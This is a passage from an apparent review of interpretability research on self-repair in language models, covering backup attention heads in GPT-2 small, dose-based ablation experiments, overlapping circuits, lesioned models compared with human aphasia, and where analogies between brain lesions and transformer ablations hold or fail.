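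The researchers scored the rankings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, against 0.665 for the best standard method that used only the intact model. Measuring the heads only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, because that ranking also picks up heads that were important all along. Still, conditional co-ablation placed only four of the eight known backups among its top eight heads, and six among its top 20.

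This test favours the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had also found the backups by knocking out the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second answer key without any such knockout. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it, but contribute little in the intact model. Three of them were among the eight known backups. The method reached an AUC of 0.983 on this set, while ranking heads by single ablation did no better than guessing.

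The second answer key also shows that real backups are easier to detect than the one in the proof. Without ablation, ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name gave an AUC of 0.96 on the original eight. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers gave 0.93. The proof covers three other intact-state measurements. The attention measure, however, requires knowing that the task involves copying a name.

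Removing any three heads disturbs the model, so the growth might have been a general reaction to damage. To check, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and size of the change to the output. When they removed these sets instead, the AUC averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The growth therefore depended more on which heads they removed than on how much damage the removal caused.

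They also tested whether the backups' response preserves the model's performance. After ablating the name movers, they froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. This kept the backups' existing contribution and blocked only their response to the ablation. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the response was helping. Freezing the method's top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random sets varied widely.

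The backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice the loss from freezing them. Other components may have compensated for the frozen backups, as the backups had for the name movers. The size of the loss also does not reliably show whether a set contains the right heads. Freezing the eight heads whose output best tracked the name movers caused a loss of 1.97, although only three of them were known backups.

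Evidence from other circuits is weaker. The researchers removed four different groups of heads from GPT-2 small, using three types of prompt for each, then froze each remaining head in turn to measure how much it helped. The scores agreed with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires knowing the primary components in advance. Removing the induction heads instead of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.36 for the known backups.

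### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues object that an ordinary ablation tests the response at a single point. That isn't enough to tell whether a component switches on or responds in proportion to the disturbance, so they varied the disturbance.

They gave four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, pairs of statements that differed in one fact, so that one was true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers call these neurons the core. Suppose a core neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the two and $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ then delivers a dose of

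$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, and −1 replaces it with the partner's. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between the two, so the neuron no longer carries information about which statement the model received.

The usual ablation methods deliver very different doses. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 2. In one pair of statements, its activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, and in another pair it is 3.5 and 2.5. The table gives the doses for the true statements.

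| Replacement value | First pair (3 and 1) | Second pair (3.5 and 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation (0) | −2 | −6 |
| Mean ablation (2) | 0 | −2 |
| Resample ablation, drawing a 3 | +1 | 0 |
| Resample ablation, drawing a 1 | −1 | −4 |

Mean ablation can strengthen the signal it is meant to remove. For the false statement in the second pair, it moves the activation from 2.5 to 2, further from the 3.5 that indicates truth. This is a dose of +2, or twice the normal signal.

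In the real models, the dose from mean ablation was near 0 on average but reached 5.1 in magnitude on some pairs. The dose from resample ablation varied with the text it drew from. This may explain part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found in self-repair, since they used resample ablation and could have given each token a different dose.

### Counterweights and relays

To measure how another component responds, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose. They then replaced the later component's activation with the one it would have on the partner statement at the corresponding dose. The resulting drop in the model's preference for the right verdict is the component's contribution, $E$. A negative value means that the component was pushing towards the wrong verdict. For doses between −1 and +1, they propose the law

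$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is the component's contribution at dose 0, and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

One neuron in Mistral, for example, contributes about −0.39 on its own and has a slope of −0.40. It therefore contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at dose 0 and roughly nothing at dose −1. The neuron works against the right verdict both in the intact model and at dose 0, but less so at dose 0. Someone who compared only those two values would report that it had compensated by 0.40.

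The researchers tested 81 later components, mostly single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. They found a reliable slope in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. A slope counted as reliable if it was distinguishable from zero, even if a straight line fitted the component's response poorly.

To test whether the relationship was linear, the researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a component's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

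A component with a sharp threshold could do about as well. Suppose it contributes nothing until the dose falls to 0, then rises steadily to 1 at dose −1. A line fitted at the three original doses predicts 0.08 at +½ and 0.58 at −½, while the true values are 0 and 0.5. The errors are 8% of the range, and the line explains 89% of the variance at these two doses. At the three original doses, it explains 75% of the variance, compared with medians of 82% to 91% in the four models.

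Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't uniquely support a straight line. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the left-out doses with about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve did so with about a sixth. The curvature was small but measurable. Beyond dose −1 the responses flattened, so the researchers couldn't test the law by extrapolating in that direction.

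Their evidence that the coupling was already there is stronger than their evidence for a linear relationship. The Mistral neuron was working against the right verdict before anyone intervened, and they found similar neurons in the other three models. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with what the core writes also tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But this alignment predicted how much a component contributed in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific to the slope.

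### The two accounts on the same heads

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the law to the name task in GPT-2 small, which allows a direct comparison. They took the two name movers in layer 9 as the core and moved these heads' outputs towards the outputs they give on the same sentence with the names swapped. Ten other heads in the circuit come later, so the change can reach them.

Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7, the head known for copy suppression, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The other negative name mover, L11H10, had a curved response that straightened when the researchers included L10H7 in the core. L10H7 had apparently been absorbing much of the signal that L11H10 would otherwise have responded to.

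The researchers conclude that the backup seen in earlier work is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. But these results cover only four of the eight known backups. Two others are in layer 9, which the intervention could not affect, and the remaining two, L10H1 and L10H6, showed no detectable slope. The paper also labels L11H6 a backup, but it isn't one of the original eight. The count also depends on how the researchers calculate the contributions, since all ten heads passed under the convention they had used for true and false statements.

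Gong and colleagues chose L10H6 to illustrate a dormant backup. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they ablated three name movers. The two results are compatible because the other experiment altered two name movers rather than removing three, and measured the head's total effect rather than its direct contribution.

The experiments also removed different information. At dose 0, the core's output is the average of its outputs for the two names. It no longer indicates which name is right, but it keeps everything the two outputs have in common. If that common part suppresses L10H6, zero ablation will remove that suppression and changing the dose will not. This would fit McDougall and colleagues' finding that most backup heads respond to something other than the part of the name movers' output that raises Mary's logit.

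The word "counterweight" adds to the confusion because it suggests opposition, but a head needs only a negative slope to count as one. A head that contributes 0.05 in the intact model and 0.10 at dose 0 qualifies, although it supports the right answer both times. The known backups resemble this head. Together they contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they already supported the right answer, and the ablation had no net opposition to remove. "Dormant" is misleading too, since 0.57 is about a third of what they contributed after the ablation.

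Gong and colleagues also partially ablated the name movers, scaling down their outputs in steps, and measured how much further the logit difference fell when they ablated a backup as well.

| Share of name movers' output removed | Average further loss from ablating a known backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The average response starts above zero and rises in an almost exactly straight line, by 0.014 or 0.015 at each step. The researchers present this as evidence that the model recruits backups gradually, but it fits a coupling that was already in place at least as well.

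According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that interactions between components on the name task grow in proportion to the size of the change an experimenter makes, and that their sign depends on each component's role. This offers some further support for a graded response.

Component B fits both descriptions. If a share $s$ of A's output remains, B writes $2 - 2s$. In the intact network, $s$ is 1 and the $-2s$ term cancels B's own contribution of 2, so B writes nothing and is dormant. But B follows the same linear rule before and after the ablation.

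### Release and backup in one model

The two processes can also occur together. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads that retrieve the right name and divided the repair into its sources. Their accounting is

$$H = D - R - B - N,$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution lost with the ablated heads and $H$ is the drop in the logit difference that remains. $R$ is the release of suppression by copy-suppression heads, $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

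In GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small, the researchers ablated the ten most important retrieval heads. Repair was 0.97, including 0.32 from released suppression and 0.51 from the other components. The copy-suppression heads had lowered the logit difference by only 0.41 in the intact model, so there was little left to release. When the researchers ablated 20 or more heads, the response of the other components was at least twice as large as the release. Existing suppression therefore can't explain most of the repair in this model, although the other components might still follow fixed rules.

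The researchers also removed the retrieval heads' output from only the input of selected later heads, leaving it in place for the rest of the model. The copy-suppression heads still responded, but the backup heads hardly changed or contributed slightly less. This suggests that copy-suppression heads read the retrieval heads' output directly, while backup heads respond to changes that reach them through other components. An indirect connection can still be fixed rather than switched on by the removal, but a test of how well one head's output matches another's input could miss it.

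Gupta and colleagues found that larger Pythia models recovered less when the same direct contribution, 0.5, was removed from each. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, ended up slightly better than before, while the largest, with 12 billion, was left with a drop of 0.38. Before the removal, suppression was also much weaker in the largest model (0.2) than in the smallest (1.1).

The largest model still had backups that helped. In a second experiment with a larger deficit, its attention heads' changes added up to only 0.07, but when the researchers froze the heads that had responded most helpfully, the loss grew from 0.58 to 0.88. The researchers suggest that other heads may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the benefit, but they did not test this. If so, the total response can be small even when individual heads respond strongly.

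Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 18 language models by Mark Oskin, in which the contributions opposing the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those supporting it. An ablation could therefore remove a lot of opposition. But it would remove only the part that depends on the ablated component, and opposition to the predicted token isn't necessarily a response to that component.

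### Telling a threshold from a line

Much of the evidence for a straight line comes from averages, which can hide switches. If ten heads each turned on abruptly, the first when the name movers had lost 10% of their output, the second at 20%, and so on, the average would climb in ten equal steps. Measurements at a few doses would then look like a line. The nearly straight response of the eight known backups could likewise come from averaging abrupt switches across heads and prompts.

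A better experiment would follow one backup head on one prompt at a time, reducing the name movers' output in many small steps. If the coupling is always active, the first small reduction should change the head's output. If the head has a threshold instead, its output should stay the same until the reduction is large enough. The experiment would also have to hold the outputs of the other backups and the negative heads fixed, since L10H7 changed the shape of L11H10's response.

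The experiment should also raise the name movers' output above its normal level. If A writes 3 instead of 2, the line $2 - 2s$ gives −1 for B's output, but B's rule, max(0, 2 − a), gives 0. Ahmad and colleagues used no dose above +1, and Gong and colleagues only scaled the name movers down. Both experiments stopped at the point where B's output levels off at 0.

Patrawala and colleagues scaled whole layers both below and above their intact level, and the next layer responded almost linearly, with no sign of a threshold at the intact state. This suggests that the correction between neighbouring layers comes from a coupling that was already active. But GPT-2 lacks that correction, so the result provides little evidence about its backup heads. Individual heads can also switch on within a layer that responds smoothly as a whole.

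The researchers should run the experiment twice, once reducing the name movers' whole output and once reducing only the part that distinguishes one name from the other. A head like L10H6 might respond to the first reduction but not the second. Its slope on the dose axis would then be near zero even though it follows a regular rule. To limit the risk of unnatural states, the increases could stay within the range that the name movers reach on other prompts.

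According to Ahmad and colleagues, a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model but becomes active under ablation would be evidence against their view. They call this genuine gating, and their experiments don't rule it out.

Attention heads may be somewhere in between. A head divides its attention using a smooth function that is nearly flat when one option is far behind and steep when two options are close. Suppose a backup head chooses between Mary and one other token, and Mary's attention score starts 4 points behind. If an ablation closes the gap at a steady rate, the first point raises the head's attention to Mary from 2% to 5%, while the last point raises it from 27% to 50%. With only a few measurements, this head would look like a switch, although its response has no threshold.

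## Where the comparison between brains and transformers holds and where it fails

When the name mover heads in GPT-2 small are removed, backup heads write the name instead, much as a monkey's frontal eye field can direct its gaze after the superior colliculus is destroyed. The lessons of lesion research apply to language models only as far as this similarity holds, and it fails in several places.

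### Are transformers degenerate?

If parts count as degenerate whenever they differ in structure and do the same job, then almost any parts of a transformer that do the same job are degenerate, because no two heads have the same weights. But all heads have the same design and differ only in their weights, like the pyloric circuits that share a wiring diagram.

*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* proposes a behavioural test for degeneracy. Parts that agree in one setting are degenerate, rather than exact copies, if they diverge in settings where nobody selected them for agreement. The paper cites an experiment on two circuits that drive the gastric mill, the teeth in a crab's stomach. The circuits behaved alike at first, diverged under one disturbance, and remained indistinguishable under another. Parts that don't diverge in one test may therefore still be degenerate.

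By this standard, some of the eight backup heads are probably degenerate with the name movers. They can write the same name, but in the intact model two of them attend equally to both names and two attend mainly to the repeated one, which an exact copy of a name mover would not do. The case is weaker for the other four, which already behaved much like name movers.

The answer also depends on how finely we divide the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10% of parts that scored as most important. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples. This circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the parts selected for a single example when the parts were whole heads and MLPs, and 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons.

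The coarse circuits recurred partly because they served almost every task. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different scoring method. This is multifunctionality, one part with many roles, rather than degeneracy. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. Their low reuse might reflect degeneracy, with different neurons doing the same job on different examples, but it might also arise because two science questions require different facts.

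### Two circuits that barely overlap

A more direct way to look for degeneracy is to search one model for several circuits that perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for the name task in GPT-2. Each circuit is a set of edges, and each edge carries one component's output to a later component. A circuit had to choose the right name with all edges outside it set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

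The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the model's total, and both produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, about twice the roughly 46 expected for random sets of the same sizes. The circuits from 20 such searches had just 11 edges in common.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active at the same time in the normal model, unlike backups, which become active only after a failure. Their own knockouts make this doubtful. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second one's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. If the second circuit could produce the answer independently, the model should still have been able to do the task. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. The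 search also favored circuits whose removal broke the task, so it was poorly suited to finding parts that the model could do without.

They also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose 20 edges each add between 0 and 1 to the right name's lead. They form about a million subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 20, so many subsets must have nearly equal totals. Even subsets with different totals can produce the same choice, because the model picks the right name whenever its lead is positive. But this argument applies to any large network in which contributions add up, whether or not one part can replace another.

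Their smallest circuit is a good reason not to assume that a circuit that works in isolation shows how the full model works. It has only three edges, from the input to the first MLP, from there to the head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output, and it chose the right name 86.7% of the time. In this circuit L10H7, the copy-suppression head, receives no information about where to attend, so it should spread its attention evenly. John appears twice and Mary once, so the head would suppress John about twice as much. The circuit can therefore pick Mary just because her name appears less often. In the intact model, the same head attends to Mary and suppresses her name, even though it is the right answer.

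Knocking out any one of these edges in the full model left accuracy above 99%, while knocking out any two reduced it to about 31%. This result is hard to interpret. It looks like a classic case of hidden substitutes, but the edges form a single chain, so the first cut should already break it. The second cut must therefore lower accuracy in some other way.

Removing all three edges from the circuits found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers excluded the edges from the search, it found no circuit that was right more than 80% of the time. The search succeeded again after they split the sentences by the order of the names, and they took this as evidence that no edge is indispensable. However, the split makes the task easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can pick the first name without detecting which one is repeated.

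### Circuits that differ without computing anything different

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits that look different also behave differently. In its copying task, a model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and must then produce the sixth. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band, from rare to very common, and a fifth, the control, mixed the bands. To find each circuit, an automated search removed every edge that could be cut with little change to the output. Running the search three times per condition on each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

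In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges, and circuits from different bands shared 36.6%. Changing the band therefore mattered little more than repeating the search with a fresh sample of words. The edges found in only one band were not specialised for it. Adding them to the edges that all five conditions shared helped in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own, depending on the model. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most conditions shared alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

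To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the rules used different components in six of these models, and the method correctly found circuits that differed in structure and behaviour.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compare their result to biological degeneracy, but under the behavioural test it counts against degeneracy. Degenerate circuits might diverge when word frequency changes, and these circuits mostly continued to work. The clearest exception was in the largest model, where circuits found with common words were right on only 71.7% of rare-word sequences, while circuits found with rare words were right on 92.1% of common-word sequences. The researchers attribute the gap to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits contained more edges. Another kind of change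 might still make the circuits behave differently, as one disturbance did in the crab.

There is also little sign of a second route that could take over. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to below 0.5% in the other six. The simplest reading is that each model has one copying mechanism, with many optional edges that a search may or may not include.

### All subsets of twelve neurons

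Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of a small group of neurons instead of using an automated search for circuits. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The right answer, Scar, requires first identifying the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, but never did so when the neurons were chosen at random.

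Yavuz then measured all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer, and sometimes two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it. Among questions where the full group changed the answer, this happened for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

Separate sets of neurons can each change an answer without being substitutes for one another. Suppose a model favors "Scar" over "Simba" by 2.5 logits, and replacing the activation of any one of six neurons reduces that lead by 1. Replacing any three reverses the answer, so there are ten ways to split the six into two groups that each reverse it. But no neuron compensates for the loss of another, because each only adds its own 1 logit to the lead.

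Yavuz's measurements fit this account well. The sum of the neurons' separate effects, multiplied by one scaling factor, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed from a simple sum by more than the threshold. Knocking out a subset did slightly less on average than the sum of its single knockouts, whereas backups would make it do more. Separate subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's lead was under 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data, but the pattern is what one would expect if small shares add up.

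### Different searches and different training runs

Some of the variety among circuits comes from the researcher's tools. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, two scoring methods applied to the same task selected component circuits that overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one of these methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method thus changed the circuit more than changing the task did, and a difference caused by the method is not evidence about whether the model has spare parts.

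Results aren't always this unstable. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, split the weights of a small transformer into simple pieces and looked for the ones it needed to complete two lines of Python code. Two searches from different random starting points largely agreed. But their method looks for as few active pieces as possible, and they warn that it may leave out redundant mechanisms, so two searches could agree and both miss the same backup.

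Researchers also use "degeneracy" for the fact that many settings of a network's weights give the same training loss. For example, in a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, doubling the first weight and halving the second leaves the output unchanged. But a trained model has only one of these settings, so the existence of the others doesn't give it a part that can take over after an ablation.

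In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers on the same task from different random starting weights. Their final weights had almost nothing in common. In each model, three directions out of 64 in the internal activations were both necessary and sufficient for the task. These directions differed between models, but after a change of coordinates they carried nearly the same information, with correlations of about 0.99. The models had therefore learned much the same computation but represented it in different coordinates.

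Larger models sometimes differ more deeply. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task, where earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Models from the same family scored 0.73 or 0.92 on average on a measure of whether two models' internal activations suggest the same algorithm, and models from different families scored 0.13. This resembles the variation that Marder and her colleagues found between animals. It is a reason for caution about generalising from one model to another, but we can't use it to predict what knocking out a head will do in either.

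The best evidence for degeneracy inside a single transformer still comes from backup heads, because experimenters removed one part and found that others then contributed more. Finding several circuits adds little to that evidence.

### Lesioned language models and aphasia

If brains and transformers divide up language in similar ways, damaging them should produce similar symptoms. Two groups have compared damaged models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language abilities after brain damage, and reached different conclusions.

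Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five models of about a billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion affected one weight matrix in one layer, either one of four in the attention heads or one of three in the MLP. The five levels of severity ranged from no damage to zeroing the whole matrix, and the levels in between zeroed a random share of its weights. The models answered prompts from a written aphasia test, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which symptoms each answer showed. It also marked 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of patients' speech, including 1,000 from people without aphasia.

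| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The overall rates are hard to compare because they depend on how much damage the researchers inflicted and on which models. For example, models trained to follow instructions showed 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions. Repetition is also common when models always choose the most likely next token, as these did.

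The combinations of symptoms are better evidence of a difference. In a smaller set of texts marked by speech therapists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with three in models. Under the researchers' rule, 50 of the 306 human texts matched a classical type of aphasia, as did none of the 255 model texts. Patients' symptoms may cluster because a stroke damages neighbouring regions that share a blood supply. A lesion to one matrix does not damage neighbouring parts in this way, so part of this difference could come from the shape of the damage rather than the organisation of language.

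The lesions did reveal some organisation in the models. Damaging attention produced a slightly different mix of symptoms from damaging MLPs, and the difference went in the same direction in all three families. Grammar problems peaked after damage to the earliest layers, while false starts and sound-like errors peaked after damage about 60% of the way through. Like earlier studies, Roll and colleagues found that some lesions resembled some types of aphasia more than others, but that the differences were much larger than these resemblances.

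Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*. They added random noise to the weights of single layers in a 13-billion-parameter model, then asked it to name pictures and complete sentences. They sorted its errors into six types, such as words with a related meaning and words with a similar sound. They had already fitted formulas that predict damage to 24 brain regions from a person's mix of errors, using data from 214 stroke patients for naming and 184 for sentences. They applied these formulas to the model's errors to get a predicted brain lesion.

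To judge the prediction, they averaged the actual lesions of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's. The predicted lesion resembled this average more than it resembled the lesions of random patients in 67.1% of the naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence conditions. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

This test can't show that the model is organised like a brain, because it doesn't use the location of the damage in the model. Suppose someone invented error scores by averaging those of two patients. The formulas would predict the lesion that usually goes with such errors, and the five most similar patients would tend to have that lesion, so the invented scores could pass the test without any language model. The same problem affects the finding that errors of meaning pointed to one set of brain regions and errors of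 sound to another, since the formulas were derived from patient data that already contained that link.

A more useful experiment would test whether damage to particular layers reliably produces particular human-like patterns of error. Fridriksson and colleagues report that errors of meaning peaked when they added noise to layers 8 to 20 of 40, and that the first five layers were fairly robust. Roll and colleagues found early layers to be the most important, but with different models, tests and kinds of damage. Both groups' results give reason not to treat symptoms in patients and models as equivalent just because they share a name. Fridriksson and colleagues note that a patient who says nothing may be unable to retrieve a word, while a badly damaged model may say nothing because its whole process of producing text has collapsed.

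### Models don't recover by themselves

Self-repair leaves the weights unchanged, so a model that has lost a head doesn't heal, practise or become more excitable, however many times it runs. Knocking out a head is therefore much more like acutely silencing a brain region than like a lesion that an animal has lived with for weeks. The closest match is the recovery seen in mouse premotor cortex, which corrected its activity within one trial.

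Compensation after damage is stronger evidence about how the intact system was wired in transformers than in most animals. A monkey that performs normally a month after surgery may be using something it learned during that month. But when later heads make up for an ablated one, they must be using connections that were there before the ablation, even if those connections did little on that input in the intact model.

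Otchy and colleagues could watch a zebra finch's song return without Nif, and recovery like this helps show whether a lost part was permissive or instructive. A model doesn't recover on its own, so researchers can instead replace the missing component's output with its usual average and see whether performance returns at once. If it does, the component was supplying a constant that the rest of the model needed, at least on those inputs.

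Retraining after pruning corresponds to recovery from a chronic lesion, and good performance afterwards is equally weak evidence of what each part did before. Retraining also gives a model more help than rehabilitation gives a patient, who has no undamaged copy of themselves to learn from. Shrestha and colleagues trained their pruned models on answers that the intact versions had written.

### Only later components can respond

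Within a single prediction, information in a transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones. If an experimenter ablates a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, only the last three MLPs and the 24 heads in layers 10 and 11 can change their outputs in response.

This can rule out some candidates for compensation with certainty. Two of the eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups are in layer 9. No name mover is in an earlier layer, so ablating the name movers can't change what these two heads write. If their measured contribution rises, the cause must be the final rescaling.

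Such an argument rarely works for brains. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* describes how neurons in the spinal cord drive the muscles, whose length and tension feed back to the same neurons. When spinal activity and movement change together, either could be the cause. Feedback also allows a kind of recovery that transformers lack. In mice, the intact hemisphere restored the activity of the silenced one, but nothing can restore a head's output while an experimenter is overwriting it.

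Because information flows one way through a transformer, a head near the end has few components after it that could compensate for its loss. Little repair after that loss may therefore reflect the head's position and not the importance of its job. This makes the difference in repair between early and late heads weak evidence of which ones have substitutes.

Feedback returns when a model writes more than one token, because its output becomes part of its input. In the study by Roll and colleagues, one damaged model wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. Once that sentence is in the text, even the undamaged early layers are processing abnormal input. Measuring the logits of a single token avoids this problem, but tests based on long answers mix the lesion's immediate effect with the effects of the model's earlier mistakes.

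### Why spare capacity exists

Animals have always had to survive injuries, mutations and cell death, so natural selection could favour brains that cope with damage. Most language models are trained without any ablation, though GPT-2 was trained with dropout. Edelman and Gally's evolutionary argument is therefore no reason to expect substitute components in a transformer.

Some redundancy can still arise from ordinary training. Schiffman trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 53. Any one of 26 different rotations is enough to do this. Training included weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Soon after the models had learned the rule, they used about 15 dimensions of their activations for it. With ten times as much training, they used about 50, because they had spread the computation over almost all the rotations. The number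 of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but an experimenter now had to remove many more to make the model fail.

The weight decay penalty explains why, because it grows with the square of each rotation's strength. Suppose the right answer needs a total push of 1, and all rotations are equally useful. One rotation of strength 1 gives a penalty of 1. Two of strength ½ give ¼ + ¼ = ½, and 26 of strength 1/26 give only 1/26. Spreading the work out gives the smallest penalty, even though no part ever fails. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after the models had learned the rule, the spreading largely stopped.

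This account explains redundancy but not self-repair, because each rotation contributes part of the computation and none contributes more when another is lost. It also comes from a toy task with an unusual number of equally good solutions. Still, it shows that a model's tolerance of damage is weak evidence that training selected for tolerance. If compensation is only a side effect of a head's normal function, as in copy suppression, there is no reason to expect it to help with a different kind of damage.

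Researchers can at least test such explanations for models by changing one part of the training and training a model again, as Schiffman did, but they can't rerun the evolution of the brain with injuries removed.

### A zero is not a hole

A dead neuron is silent, as a healthy neuron is much of the time. Many components in a transformer never output anything close to zero, so setting them to zero is less natural than silencing a neuron. Yavuz gives an example from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions, and the neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect.

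But replacing the 12 activations with those from other questions about capitals had no noticeable effect. The activations were nearly constant, typically about 2.5 and varying by about 0.1 between questions. The model depended on this constant value, and there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular city. In this respect they closely resemble a permissive brain area, and a standard comparison with random neurons would not have revealed the resemblance.

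Zeroing weights can also leave a component active. Roll and colleagues sometimes zeroed a matrix that helps determine which tokens an attention head attends to. The head's attention must still add up to 100%, so it spreads evenly, and the head continues to output a blend of information from all the tokens it can attend to. This is more like making a brain region fire indiscriminately than like removing it. The noise Fridriksson and colleagues used also leaves the damaged layer active. Roll and colleagues got similar results when they replaced weights with the weights' average instead of zero, so their main findings don't depend on using zero.

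Ablating part of a transformer doesn't damage neighbouring parts or trigger repair, as brain surgery can, so experimenters can be more certain which part they removed. Ablation is less reliable for working out what the part did, unless they also try replacement values that the part could naturally produce.

### Many lesions in one individual

An experimenter can ablate a head, restore it perfectly and run the same sentence again. Monkeys in the experiments on area LIP carried what they learned in one session over to the next, but restoring a model's weights removes all effects of the ablation. Any difference between the two runs is therefore due to the ablation, apart from small numerical errors. When Yavuz repeated measurements at low precision with the sentences grouped differently, some results changed by up to half a logit.

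Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons because each test could start again from the intact network. Freezing is an even bigger advantage. It let Gong and colleagues block only the backup heads' response to an ablation, whereas silencing a second brain region removes its normal contribution along with any compensation. Evidence that one part compensates for another can therefore be much stronger in transformers than in brains.

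Knockout studies in transformers are weaker than animal lesion studies in that they test few individuals. A typical lesion study has several animals with one or two lesions each, while most knowledge of backup heads comes from thousands of lesions to a single trained network, GPT-2 small. Roll and colleagues scored 112,426 outputs, but from only five models, and Fridriksson and colleagues tested all their conditions on one. Repeating a measurement on the same model makes the result more precise but doesn't show that it holds for other models. Sun and Toneva's comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia suggests that results may not carry over from one model to another, even on the name task.
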